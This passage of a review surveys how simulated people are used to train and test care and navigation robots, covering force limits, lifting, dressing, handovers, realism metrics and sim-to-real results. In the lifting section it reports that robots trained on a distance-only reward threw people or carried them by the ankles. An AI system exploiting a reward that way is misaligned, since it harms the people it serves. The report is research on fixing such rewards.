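*K* is the stiffness and *D* is the damping. When the robot presses on the abdomen, the shell dents and passes force to the bones, which can move the joints. The person never moves voluntarily. To set the softness, the team had a real robot push the forearm and abdomen of a nursing manikin, then adjusted the simulation until its curve of force against depth matched the manikin's.

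In published measurements, pressure starts to hurt at 100 N on the muscles of the forearm and upper arm, and at 60 N on the abdomen. He and colleagues set the force limits at 35% of those values, or 35 N and 21 N. They tested three existing ways of controlling a robot, giving each 140 attempts at touching, pushing or scrubbing.

A controller that used a language model to choose among prepared movements completed 72.9% of the tasks, but only 56.4% within the force limits. VoxPoser, which plans movements from a map of good and bad places for the hand, stayed within the limits on every task it completed, but it completed only 27.9%. It usually reached the right place and then pressed too weakly to scrub or push. A general-purpose robot model with no training for this work completed one task, but touched the wrong part of the body while doing it.

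The drop from 72.9% to 56.4% depends on the 35% margin. With the full pain thresholds as limits, the first controller would have lost only one of its 102 successes. But the limits don't cover everything that could hurt. In the typical push, all three controllers moved one of the person's joints to the end of its range, which did not count against them.

The manikin is also a poor substitute for a patient, and the team reused its forearm softness for the upper arm. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) instead copies how clinicians wash people. Its simulated body is rigid and motionless, and the researchers call the remaining gap between simulation and reality substantial.

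### Lifting a person

Helping someone out of a chair depends on what that person does. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated person to cooperate. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards for taking part, such as by raising the head and keeping the feet on the floor. A second network, trained on recordings of six people, rewarded movements that looked human.

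The simulated person can't stand up alone. When the team reran 60 successful attempts but made the robot stop lifting partway, the person failed to stand in all of them. To represent frailty, the team cut the strength of the person's joints to as little as a quarter.

| Strength of the people in training | Success at helping people of mixed strength to stand |
|---|---|
| Full strength only | 90.3% |
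| Quarter strength only | 94.0% |
| Both | 95.7% |

Practice with weak people seems to prepare a robot for strong ones better than the reverse, although the differences are small compared with the variation between groups of tests. The robot also succeeded in 74.0% of attempts at the harder task of lifting a person and carrying them elsewhere.

In tests with a real manikin, the robot's arms did not reliably rise high enough to help a person stand. After the team retrained the policy on five real demonstrations, totalling just over six minutes, the robot helped one able-bodied person to their feet. The robot does not control how hard it lifts. It moved slowly, and an operator had an emergency stop.

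*Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes training a human-shaped robot to carry a person from a bed to a wheelchair. When the reward measured only how close the person was to the chair, some versions of the robot threw the person or carried them upside down by the ankles. The researchers fixed this by rewarding progress only while chosen points on the robot's body stayed close to matching points on the person's.

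To imitate spasms, the simulator pushed the person's chest at random with a force of 300 to 500 N. Robots trained this way held the person closer, with one hand over the shoulder. This made the carry more secure, but a tighter hold may be less comfortable.

The physical robot then moved a 15 kg mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human help. It replayed movements recorded in simulation, so it could not have responded to a real spasm. The simulated people weighed 11 to 33 kg because the robot can carry only about 35 kg, which is less than most adults weigh.

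### Dressing an arm that moves

Cloth makes simulation even harder. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot trained to pull a sleeve onto simulated arms of many sizes and positions, none of which moved. The simulator became unstable when a moving arm touched cloth, and its forces were too inaccurate for the robot to learn from.

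The team therefore used simulation only for the first stage. Next, the robot dressed eight real people in 192 trials while they moved their arms, and the team retrained it on the images and force readings from those trials. Twelve people aged 21 to 39 then took part in 264 trials, making movements such as reaching for a pocket. A trial stopped if the force passed 18 N or the participant asked to stop.

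The retrained robot covered 85% of the arm on average, and participants generally agreed that it was comfortable and used appropriate force. They rated the version trained only in simulation lower. Simulation was still useful. In a test that moved the robot from one simulator to another, the retrained policy covered 64% of the upper arm, while a similar policy trained only on the new data covered 49%.

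Other researchers don't attempt the transfer from simulation to real robots. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) reports 89% success over 252 real trials with moving participants, but that robot learned from real data, and the simulated tests used a separate policy.

### Taking an object from a hand

For handovers, researchers usually simulate only a hand. *HandoverSim* (Chao, Paxton and colleagues, 2022) uses 1,000 recordings of ten people picking up household objects and holding them out. It replays the hand and the object together, then freezes them in the final position. The hand lets go once both of the robot's fingers have touched the object for 0.1 seconds.

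The robot succeeds if it brings the object to a target area within 13 seconds. It fails if it drops the object or touches the hand, so HandoverSim treats contact much as Habitat does. HandoverSim does not measure how hard the robot pulls, and the hand never moves to help.

Chao and colleagues tested existing methods. One, which ignored the hand when planning, succeeded in 62.5% of attempts and touched the hand in 27.8%. Another touched the hand in only 4.9%, partly because it often missed the object before getting near the fingers.

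Chao and colleagues compared the results for two of the methods with an earlier study of six real people. The methods succeeded 82% and 80% of the time with people, and 63% and 55% of the time in simulation. The same method did better in both, but a two-point difference among six people is little evidence that the simulator ranks robots correctly. Chao and colleagues attribute the higher success rates with real people to their moving the object to help the robot.

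In *Learning Human-to-Robot Handovers from Point Clouds* (2023), Christen, Hilliges and colleagues were the first to use these simulated hands to train a camera-guided robot rather than just test it. According to *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025), one part of their system monitors the scene and determines when the robot should switch from approaching to grasping.

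Recordings cover few objects, so later researchers generated the hand movements by computer. *SynH2R* (2023) trained a robot entirely on such movements. *GenH2R* (2024) compared a robot trained on generated handovers with Christen and colleagues' robot in tests with six people and five objects. When people held the object out without quick movements, the newer robot succeeded 90.0% of the time and the older one 56.7%. With longer, faster movements, the rates were 70.0% and 33.3%. These figures are consistent with 30 attempts per robot in each setting, enough to show a real advantage. The robots also differed in their training methods, so the generated hands may not explain the whole difference.

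*Toward Human-Robot Teaming* (2025) trains a robot on simulated views from a camera on its hand, then tests it with real participants.

### Handing an object over

A robot that gives someone a pair of scissors must leave the handles free. *R2HandoverSim* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2026) tests such handovers with a motionless simulated hand and 16 objects. The robot has to find a path, hold the object securely, bring it near the palm and avoid touching the hand. For objects such as screwdrivers, its fingers must also not cover the part the person needs.

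The team ran four methods in simulation and then with 30 people, who did 600 trials and rated each method from 1 to 5.

| Method | Success, simulated | Touched the simulated hand | Success, real people | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-Handover | 67.9% | 6.3% | 73.3% | 3.7 |
| Contact-Handover | 66.2% | 3.6% | 56.7% | 2.4 |
| FC-Handover | 59.6% | 6.6% | 63.3% | 2.9 |
| Handover-VA | 51.9% | 10.2% | 60.0% | 2.8 |

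Contact-Handover touched the simulated hand least often, but people rated it the least safe. Errors in its real camera data led it to grip objects where people wanted to hold them, so people had to reach awkwardly or the object slipped. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the method that came first in simulation also came first with real people. However, it led by only 1.7 points in simulation, and the method that came second there came last with real people.

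### Frail people

When these studies report participants' age or health, the participants were young or able-bodied. They could hold an arm up, turn a wrist towards a badly presented cup and tell the robot to stop. Even so, most participants in Hao and colleagues' first round of dressing trials had tired arms by the end.

The researchers also arranged how each task started. In Hao and colleagues' study, the robot already held the garment, and the participant's arm began within the robot's reach. An arm hanging limp beside a wheelchair would first need lifting, and Assistive Gym's robots did worst at that task.

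Force limits based on pain work only for people who can feel it. Someone with a spinal cord injury may not notice a sponge pressing too hard, and fragile skin may tear at a force that a healthy adult finds comfortable. A manikin calibrated to feel like flesh gives no information about either risk.

Three of Zhang and colleagues' four methods did better with real people than in simulation, as did both methods in Chao and colleagues' comparison. Both teams say this was at least partly because people adjusted to the robot. Someone with little movement in their hands can't do that, so the lower simulation results may better predict how these robots would perform for them.

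## Whether more lifelike simulated people train better robots

Most of the teams described so far want their simulated people to behave more like real ones. Many assume that a robot learns more from a closer copy of the people it will eventually meet. Developers of self-driving cars make the same assumption. *Driving is a Game* (2025), for example, calls realistic simulated drivers crucial for developing better driving software and evaluating it.

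In training, simulated people give the robot experience to learn from. In testing, they stand in for real people so that researchers can predict how the robot will behave with real people. A simulated person could work well for one purpose and badly for the other.

### Objective mismatch

A similar problem was already known in robots that choose actions by predicting their results. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named it *objective mismatch*. Engineers train the prediction model to be accurate and then use it to earn reward, but accuracy does not guarantee high reward. A model might predict the swing of a curtain perfectly but get the position of the table's edge wrong, which matters much more when the robot is carrying a glass. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert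 and colleagues, 2023) surveyed later work and concluded that accurate predictions often do not lead to better actions.

The mismatch also appears around real people. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 participants, two at a time, build towers of blocks while a robot drove between their tables. The robot used five prediction methods in turn, ranging from ignoring people to using a neural network. The usual accuracy score, the average distance between where people were predicted to go and where they went, did not reliably indicate how well the robot got around or what people thought of it. However, the robot used its predictions to plan and did not train with simulated people.

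### Eight drivers and six givers

In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues at Monash University (2026) tested whether the mismatch extends to simulated people as training partners. Their two tasks were driving on a motorway and taking an object from someone's hand.

For the first task, they used drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways. Three of their eight driver models, Gipps, Krauß and IDM, follow written rules about speed, safe gaps and changing lanes. The team fitted some of these models' settings to the recordings. Another three are neural networks that learned to copy the recorded drivers. The last two accelerate and steer at random, without using the recordings.

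For the second task, the team used 1,281 recorded movements of people handing over a baton. Three of the six giver models ignore the other person's hand. One moves in a smooth straight line, one follows part of an ellipse, and one, called a movement primitive, reproduces the shapes of recorded movements with some variation. The other three are neural networks that choose the giver's next movement from the recent positions of both hands.

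Jiang and colleagues divided the recordings in two and built two versions of each fitted model, one from each part. They trained a separate robot policy with each model's first version, repeating the training three times, then tested every policy with the second versions of all the models. Each driving policy was therefore tested in eight kinds of traffic, and each handover policy with six kinds of giver. A policy's overall score was its average reward across these tests.

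### Measuring how lifelike a movement is

A recorded movement contains too many numbers to compare directly, so the team summarised each one. They used principal component analysis, which keeps the main ways in which movements differ, and a neural network trained to compress a movement and then reconstruct it. Either method turns each movement into a point, so the recorded people's movements form one cloud of points and the simulated people's movements form another.

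*Fréchet distance* compares the centres and spreads of the two clouds:

*FD = |μ_s − μ_h|² + Tr(Σ_s + Σ_h − 2(Σ_s Σ_h)^½)*

Here *μ_s* and *μ_h* are the average positions of the simulated and human clouds, and *Σ_s* and *Σ_h* are matrices that describe their spreads. *Tr* adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower distance means a closer match. If each movement were a single number, the formula would become:

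*(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²*

The recorded drivers, for example, averaged 31.2 m/s with a standard deviation of 5.3. IDM averaged 28.1 with a standard deviation of 2.6, which gives a distance of about 16. One of the neural networks matched the recorded drivers' figures so closely that its distance would be about 0.03, yet its crash rate was 49%.

*Density* and *coverage* look at individual points. Around each recorded movement, imagine a ball just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest recorded neighbour. Then:

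*density = times a simulated movement falls inside a ball ÷ (k × number of simulated movements)*

*coverage = balls containing at least one simulated movement ÷ number of recorded movements*

Density is high when simulated people stick to common human behaviour, and it can exceed 1 because the balls overlap. Coverage is high when they reproduce most of the range of human behaviour. A simulated person who only repeated one typical handover could have high density but almost no coverage.

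The team also compared everyday features, such as speed and the gap to the car in front, using *KL divergence*, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

### Scoring the measures by regret

Each measure ranks one model as the most lifelike. To find out whether that model was also a good training partner, Jiang and colleagues calculated the measure's *regret*:

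*regret = (best score − score of the policy trained with the chosen model) ÷ (best score − worst score)*

A regret of 0 means that the measure chose the best training partner, and 1 means that it chose the worst. The figures in this example are invented:

| Simulated person | Fréchet distance | Score of the policy trained with them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 16 |
| B | 5 | 20 |
| C | 9 | 10 |

If we choose by Fréchet distance, we pick A, and the regret is (20 − 16) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.4. Choosing one of the three at random would give an average regret of 0.47, so the measure helps very little in this case.

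Regret does not show how large the differences between policies are. If the three policies had scored 19.6, 20 and 19, the regret would still be 0.4, but the choice would hardly matter. Jiang and colleagues also use a questionable benchmark for random choice, the average regret of all their measures. That average depends on how good the measures are, whereas the regret of a random choice among the models would not.

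### No measure worked in both tasks

The team repeated the calculations with different numbers of principal components and compression networks of different sizes. The table gives the range of regret for the main measures.

| Measure | Driving | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, principal components | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance, compression network | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density, principal components | 0.01 to 0.85 | 0.07 |
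| Density, compression network | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Coverage, principal components | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Coverage, compression network | 0.00 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Average KL divergence of the features | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the handover task, Fréchet distance ranked the worst training partner first in all 14 configurations. Average KL divergence ranked the best partner first in driving but the worst first in the handover task. Density did best overall, but it still ranked poor partners first in most of the driving configurations that used the compression network. The results could also depend on technical details unrelated to people. In one case, doubling the width of the compression network's layers from 128 to 256 units raised the regret of Fréchet distance in driving from 0.01 to 0.85.

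The movement primitive was the worst simulated giver to train with, even though it was the closest to the recorded people in average speed, acceleration and path length, and Jiang and colleagues judged its movements to be among the most human-looking. One of the neural networks was the best, although its hand moved more slowly than a person's (0.29 m/s compared with 0.37) and much more jerkily.

### Bad drivers as good teachers

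The driving results are stranger. The table shows how often each model crashed or left the road and how closely its features matched those of real drivers.

| Driver model | Crash rate | Left the road | Average KL divergence (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | 0% | 0% | 0.23 |
| Krauß | 0% | 0% | 0.29 |
| IDM | 0.06% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Simple neural network | 63% | 75% | 0.03 |
| Neural network that chooses among several actions | 49% | 41% | 0.10 |
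| Neural network with memory | 45% | 5% | 0.15 |
| Random | 91% | 52% | 0.05 |
| Random, with wider steering | 98% | 87% | 0.06 |

All three neural networks trained better policies than Gipps or Krauß, although Gipps and Krauß never crashed. The simple network trained the best policies and crashed most often of the three. Jiang and colleagues report that the random drivers trained poor policies, so crashing more did not always help. But the regret scores suggest that at least one random driver trained better policies than Gipps, with a regret of 0.45 compared with 0.85.

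The last column makes it less clear that less realistic drivers trained better robots. On these features, even the random drivers match real people better than the rule-based ones do. The statistics compare speeds and gaps, but not whether the car crashes. In driving, the driver ranked most human by average KL divergence was also the best training partner, but it crashed most of the time. The study is therefore at least as much evidence against these measures as against realism.

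The overall scores also favour policies that practised in dangerous traffic, because five of the eight kinds of driver in the tests crash often and these policies had already met such drivers.

The results for individual kinds of traffic avoid that problem. Among IDM drivers, who almost never crash, the policy trained with IDM earned an average reward of 26.9, less than the policies trained with Gipps, Krauß or any of the three neural networks. So even in calm traffic, practising with the kind of people a robot will meet was not the best preparation. Jiang and colleagues found similar cases in the handover task.

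### Difficult in ways a robot can learn from

Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners may make a policy more robust, as long as their behaviour has some structure. Policies trained with rule-based drivers generally did badly among neural-network drivers, while policies trained with neural-network drivers coped fairly well with rule-based traffic. A robot surrounded by careful drivers seldom has to deal with an emergency. Drivers who drift out of their lane create many emergencies, but they still mostly behave like drivers, so the robot can learn to anticipate them. Random drivers create even more emergencies, but their behaviour has little structure for the robot to learn from.

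This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study did not vary difficulty by itself and the models differed in many other ways. The pattern was also less clear in the handover task, where the giver and receiver have the same goal. A giver who keeps pulling the object away may do little to help a robot learn to cooperate.

Earlier work with pedestrians gives some evidence that more lifelike simulated people train better robots. In *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024), training with unpredictable pedestrians reduced collisions by 75% compared with the standard version of the same method. The researchers still concluded that this training was not enough for a robot to move efficiently in new situations.

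### How far the result applies to homes

Neither task took place in a home. In the motorway task, everyone travels in the same direction and the robot has only five choices: speed up, slow down, move left, move right or carry on. In the handover task, both hands are moving points without fingers or arms, and the handover counts as complete when they come within 20 cm of each other, so the robot can't drop the baton or pinch a finger.

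The final tests also used models of people, built from recordings that the team had kept out of training. But these models were of the same types as the training models, so if a neural-network driver left the road in training, a similar one in the tests probably did too. A policy that learned to cope with this fault in the models would get credit for skill with human drivers.

Training was also short, at 40,000 steps for each driving policy, compared with about 200 million for Habitat 3.0's person-following robot. With much more practice, a policy might meet enough rare emergencies among careful drivers to learn from them, which would reduce the advantage of training with bad drivers. The study gives good reason to doubt that a high realism score identifies a good training partner, but it doesn't show which simulated residents a household robot should train with. Similarly, COOPERA's residents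 make plans that resemble real people's, but that resemblance doesn't show how much a robot learns from them.

### When human data helped

Other recent studies found that data from real people improved training, sometimes by a large margin. The closest to household robotics is by Wang and colleagues, who trained robots with pedestrians from city videos. In Arena, the robot trained with recorded pedestrians did best and the one trained with social-force pedestrians did worst. Arena's own crowds use social forces, so again, training with the kind of people in the test was not the best preparation. The robot trained with Trajectron++ came in between, reaching its goal in 70% of episodes, although Trajectron++ had learned from the same recordings.

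Wang and colleagues suggest that Trajectron++ smooths out rare behaviour that the recordings preserve. On a real four-legged robot, the policy trained with recorded pedestrians succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and the one trained with Trajectron++ in 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More human data also reduced collisions. The robot hit a pedestrian in 13.5% of episodes with a quarter of the videos, 5.0% with half and 4.4% with all of them.

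Recorded pedestrians walk naturally but ignore the robot, while social-force pedestrians react to it, so it is hard to say which are more lifelike overall. A single realism score would hide this difference.

A little human data may be enough to make a robot safer around people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a driving policy for the equivalent of about 63 years in traffic made up of copies of itself. Among recorded human drivers, it caused a collision in 2.1% of tests. They trained another version with a penalty for departing too far from a model of human driving built from 30 minutes of recordings, and it caused a collision in 0.7%. With 30 hours of recordings the rate was 0.8%, so the extra data made no clear difference to safety. Since every car in the training traffic was a copy of the policy,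 the penalty made both the learner and its partners more human, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The clearest evidence that realism helps comes from chatbots, where real people judged the results. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The team then had 283 people compare the assistants on writing tasks.

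People preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user to the original, untrained assistant 58% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the original 51% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. In automated tests, a larger version of the realistic user produced a better assistant, but using a larger language model as the role-player did not.

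Suh and colleagues' results resemble those from Monash in one respect. The assistant trained with the realistic user did at least as well with role-playing users as the assistants trained with role-playing users. But here the more human training partner was the better one. This may be because real users are difficult in a structured way. They leave out information and phrase things ambiguously, while role-players tend to be clear and cooperative. If so, realism helps when real people are harder to deal with than the less realistic simulated ones. The same may be true for household robots, since a resident can stop in a doorway to answer the phone, but nobody has run an equivalent experiment in a virtual home.

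### Tests need lifelike people

An error in how a simulated person behaves can be useful in training, but in a test it directly affects the robot's safety score. In the person-following task, for example, the same robot collided far less often once the simulated person began to step around it. If real residents step aside less readily, the lower collision rate makes the robot look safer than it would be in their homes.

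The choice of simulated people can also change how good a robot appears. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the simulated drivers changed the assessment of self-driving software. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM drivers in one such test with drivers trained on data. The researchers report that the new drivers are more realistic and more varied, and conclude that the new test is more reliable. If they are right, a company relying on the older test might pick the wrong program. But the Monash results show that a simulated driver can do well on some measures of realism and still crash very often.

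In tests of physical care, a robot can look more capable than it is if the simulated people are too easy to work with. A policy in *GenPHRI* (2026) completed a scratching task in 92% of simulated attempts with disturbances, but in only 63% of attempts with real participants who moved their arms. The researchers suggest training with more realistic simulated movement as one way to improve the policy.

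Language models are unreliable stand-ins for people in tests of software agents. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information, objected less when things went wrong and often gave higher ratings. Researchers can't correct for such errors by subtracting a fixed amount, because the errors vary with the difficulty of the task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Switching the language model that simulated the user changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

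Two robot navigation projects use different simulated people for training and testing. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), simulated people can't see the robot during training, so avoiding them is entirely up to the robot. In the tests they can see it, which the researchers consider more realistic. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) describes the same arrangement and calls the training version "ghost mode".

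This is a sensible division of labour if the people in the tests react as real ones would. The first project's test pedestrians follow a version of the social force model, so they give way according to a formula. In Stratton and colleagues' cramped workspace, real people often failed to cooperate even when the robot had made way for them. A robot tested only with people who reliably step aside could therefore look safer than it would be in a narrow hallway.

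## Whether safe conduct carries over to real people

A robot that behaves safely around simulated people may behave unsafely around real ones. The simulator may have given it each person's exact position, but in a real home it has to rely on sensors that may miss someone. Its body may also react later or move more slowly than the simulated one, and real people may do things that the simulated people never did.

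Researchers have seldom measured the combined effect. In three trials with published counts, policies trained with simulated or recorded people controlled physical robots near real people, with success rates from 18% to 95%. None of these trials followed residents through ordinary days at home.

### What the robot sees

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known measurement of the sensing problem, though it did not involve avoiding people. It tested three navigation methods in six real homes that were new to the robot. A slim wheeled robot called Stretch had to find an object, such as a bed or a potted plant, and stop within a metre of it. Each method made ten attempts in each home. The simulated results come from 20 virtual homes used in a 2022 competition for Habitat, the simulator that Habitat 3.0 later extended.

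| Method | Simulated homes | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical: builds a map and goes to the nearest unexplored area | 78% | 80% |
| Modular: builds a map and has learned where to look | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end: one network turns camera images into movements | 77% | 23% |

The end-to-end policy had learned from simulated images, and real rooms look different. The other two methods first turn the images into a floor plan marked with objects, and the plan of a real kitchen looks much like that of a simulated one. Their object recogniser can also learn from real photographs without any change to the rest of the system.

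The team then scanned one of the homes and rebuilt it in the simulator. Of four versions of the end-to-end policy, the one that did best in the replica succeeded in 80% of attempts there but failed all ten of its attempts in the real home. The version that did worst in the replica, at 50%, did best in the real home, at 30%. Ten attempts is a small number, but in this test the simulated scores were a poor guide to which version to use in the real home.

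One improvement since 2022 is that some designers now give the policy the positions of people as well as a map of the rooms. Wang and colleagues, who trained their robot on city videos, supply it with a map of walkable ground and a list of nearby people with their positions and speeds. The robot can build both from its own sensors, so the policy ran on a physical robot without retraining.

Policies that work directly from colour images have also improved, partly because they are now trained on real images. In *SocialNav*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one on about 7 million samples, including 2 million routes from internet videos and 340,000 from real robots. A robot using this policy reached its destination in 85% of real runs. That figure cannot be compared with the 23% in the earlier test, because this robot was given the coordinates of its destination, while the earlier one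 had to search for an object.

Robots still have trouble finding people. Habitat 3.0's person-following robot found people much less often without the signal giving their position. Sacco and colleagues simulate several residents in each home in Habitat 3.0c, but they assume noise-free sensors and perfect detection of people. They note that a physical robot would need extra software to detect people and tell them apart. If that software confused two residents, the robot could follow the wrong one.

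A simulated test in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* suggests what happens when a robot has to estimate people's positions. The researchers gave estimates from a simulated laser scanner to older policies that expect exact positions. Some people in the test stood still, and the estimator sometimes failed to recognise them as people. The CADRL policy ran into these motionless people in 36% of episodes, and the SARL policy in 20%.

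Neither policy had any other way to detect an obstacle, so neither could steer around people the estimator had missed. The researchers' own policy, JESSI, also receives the laser readings directly, and it hit none of those people. The team did not repeat this test with exact positions, so some of the collisions might have happened anyway. But the weakness matters in a home, where people often stand still at a sink or a cooker.

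### How its body moves

Wang and colleagues' robot came too close to a person in only one of its 20 real trials. They say it was too slow to get out of the approaching person's path in time. The physical robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2, had a limit of 0.5 m/s, while the simulated robot could move at 1.3 m/s and averaged nearly that. At 1.3 m/s, the robot takes 0.4 seconds to move half a metre, and someone walking at 1.34 m/s covers about 0.5 m in that time. At 0.5 m/s, the robot takes one second, and the person covers about 1.3 m.

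Simulated bodies can also do physically impossible things. *HA-VLN 2.0* (2025) describes a benchmark in which a robot follows written directions through buildings with up to ten simulated people. In one experiment, the robot moved in steps of one metre and the simulator checked for collisions only at the end of each step, so the robot could pass through a person and still succeed. A policy called BEVBert succeeded on 26% of routes under these conditions. When the simulator checked every 25 cm, BEVBert's success rate fell to 0.4% and its collision rate rose from 26% to 94%.

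The same benchmark gives most of its simulated robots a view in every direction at once. The physical robot has to turn on the spot before each step to get that view, and people keep walking while it turns. If a full turn took four seconds, a person could walk more than 5 m in that time. The policy would then choose its next step from images taken at different moments.

Computing time causes a smaller delay. Guo and colleagues ran their model on a remote server, which sent the robot more than five decisions a second. A person can walk up to 27 cm between decisions, plus the distance they cover while data travels to the server and back.

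### How people respond

Real people can make a robot look better or worse than it did in simulation. In the 30-person test of Habitat 3.0's chore-sharing robots, participants adapted to the robots' behaviour, and every pair finished the job. In one of the living-room runs in *HA-VLN 2.0*, a robot had planned its route past a seated volunteer and ran into them when they suddenly stood up.

Spoken answers may be easier for a robot to handle than sudden movements. Sacco and colleagues showed 20 participants pictures of what a simulated resident had seen and asked them to direct the robot to another resident. Their directions were vaguer than a language model's. For example, one participant said "I met him 10 seconds ago" but gave no distance. In 100 simulated episodes with directions from a person, the robot found its target in 72% and completed the whole task in 23%, compared with 78% and 20%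 with the language model's directions. The differences are small, so vague directions did little harm, but the people the robot had to avoid were still simulated.

### Three measured trials

The table gives the results for the best version of each robot. All three trials used a Go2.

| System | Places | People | Runs with people | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-VLN 2.0 | Living rooms, offices, hallways and lobbies, three of each | 2 to 4 volunteers, moving freely | 360 | 18% |
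| Wang and colleagues' video-trained policy | One indoor and one outdoor scene | Number not reported; scripted encounters | 20 | 95% |
| SocialNav | A street crossing, an office park and a shopping mall | Number not reported | 60 | 85% |

The published results do not include a separate count of collisions with people, the average distance between robots and people, or comfort ratings. The success rates are not comparable because the tasks and definitions of success differ.

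Of the three trials, the one in *HA-VLN 2.0* most closely resembles a home, and it is the only one that compares training with and without simulated people. The researchers tested two versions of each of two policies, one trained in empty buildings and the other in buildings with people.

| Policy and training | Success with nobody present | Success with 2 to 4 people |
|---|---|---|
| HA-VLN-CMA, trained without people | 26% | 9% |
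| HA-VLN-CMA, trained with people | 25% | 15% |
| HA-VLN-VL, trained without people | 40% | 12% |
| HA-VLN-VL, trained with people | 44% | 18% |

Training with simulated people raised success by six percentage points for both policies when real people were present. For the first policy it made almost no difference in empty rooms, so the benefit seems specific to handling people. The study describes the number of runs in two ways, but some of its success rates are possible only with the larger number, 360 per condition. With that many runs, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, although runs in the same room are not fully independent. The versions trained with people had also learned from longer directions that mention people, such as a warning that someone at the table may stand up, so part of the gain could come from understanding such warnings better.

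Even the better policy failed in more than four out of five runs with people. In living rooms, its success rate fell from 42% to 17% when people were present. The same policy succeeded on only 14% of unfamiliar routes with people in simulation, so poor transfer from simulation is probably not the main cause. The researchers report that the robot often paused or gave way, but had trouble in tight corridors and when people converged suddenly. They do not give the volunteers' ages or say how they briefed them, and their ethics statement describes the work as involving no human subjects.

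Wang and colleagues' high success rate comes from a simpler test. The robot had to travel 8 to 10 m and deal with one of five scripted encounters, and the team ran each encounter twice in each place. A run failed if the robot hit an obstacle or came within 0.3 m of a pedestrian. That limit makes sense only as a gap between their bodies, because the robot and the person would already be touching if their centres were 0.3 m apart.

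| Method | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with recorded pedestrians | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Trained with Trajectron++ pedestrians | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| MPPI, a standard planner | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The planner often kept going until a pedestrian was close, then reacted too late. Both learned policies received people's speeds, which the planner did not use, so their advantage may come partly from this extra information rather than from training.

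With 20 runs, the true failure rate of the best policy could be from about 1% to 24%. At the observed rate of 5%, a household robot that met people 20 times a day would come too close about once a day. This estimate is probably too low, because the pedestrians in the runs followed a script and did not turn back suddenly, as real people sometimes do.

SocialNav's trial took place in more natural surroundings. The robot made 20 runs between the same two points at each of three sites, and succeeded in 18 at a street crossing, 16 in an office park and 17 in a shopping mall. CityWalker, the best of four older methods, succeeded in 37 of 60 runs, compared with SocialNav's 51. In their simulated tests, Guo and colleagues count a run as successful if the robot gets within 3 m of its destination with fewer than three collisions. If they used the same rule outdoors, a robot could have hit two people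 and the run would still have counted as a success.

SocialNav's definition of social behaviour is also of little use in a home. Its main reward is for keeping away from ground where people should not walk, such as lawns and traffic lanes, and has no term for the distance to a person. Indoors, the team treats all obstacle-free floor as acceptable, so a robot could brush past people without breaking the rule.

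### Demonstrations

Xia and colleagues took a policy trained in their simulator, NavIsaacLab, and ran it without further tuning on a wheeled Scout Mini robot in a school corridor and a crowded lobby. In the corridor, the robot moved slightly to its left to make room for someone coming the other way. In the lobby, it found a way out between two approaching people and an obstacle.

Xia and colleagues conclude that their simulator is realistic enough for direct transfer. Their two examples show that transfer is possible, but not how often it works. They do not report the number of runs or people, collisions, distances or ratings. They also do not say whether anyone in the corridor or lobby knew about the test.

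JESSI ran on two physical robots, a Turtlebot4 with a laser scanner and a Loomo with a depth camera. Before each deployment, the team trained the policy further in simulation to suit the robot's sensor. The Loomo's camera covers about 60 degrees and reaches only 4 m, whereas the scanner in JESSI's initial training covered every direction up to 10 m. The team reports no success rate for either robot, so it is unclear how much the narrower view affected safety.

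The studies that introduced Falcon and Habitat 3.0c include no physical trials. Gong and colleagues tested Falcon in two sets of simulated buildings, where its collision rate with simulated people was about 43% and 42%. This shows that its behaviour carries over to new simulated buildings, where the people still avoid one another by the same formula.

### No long-term test with a household

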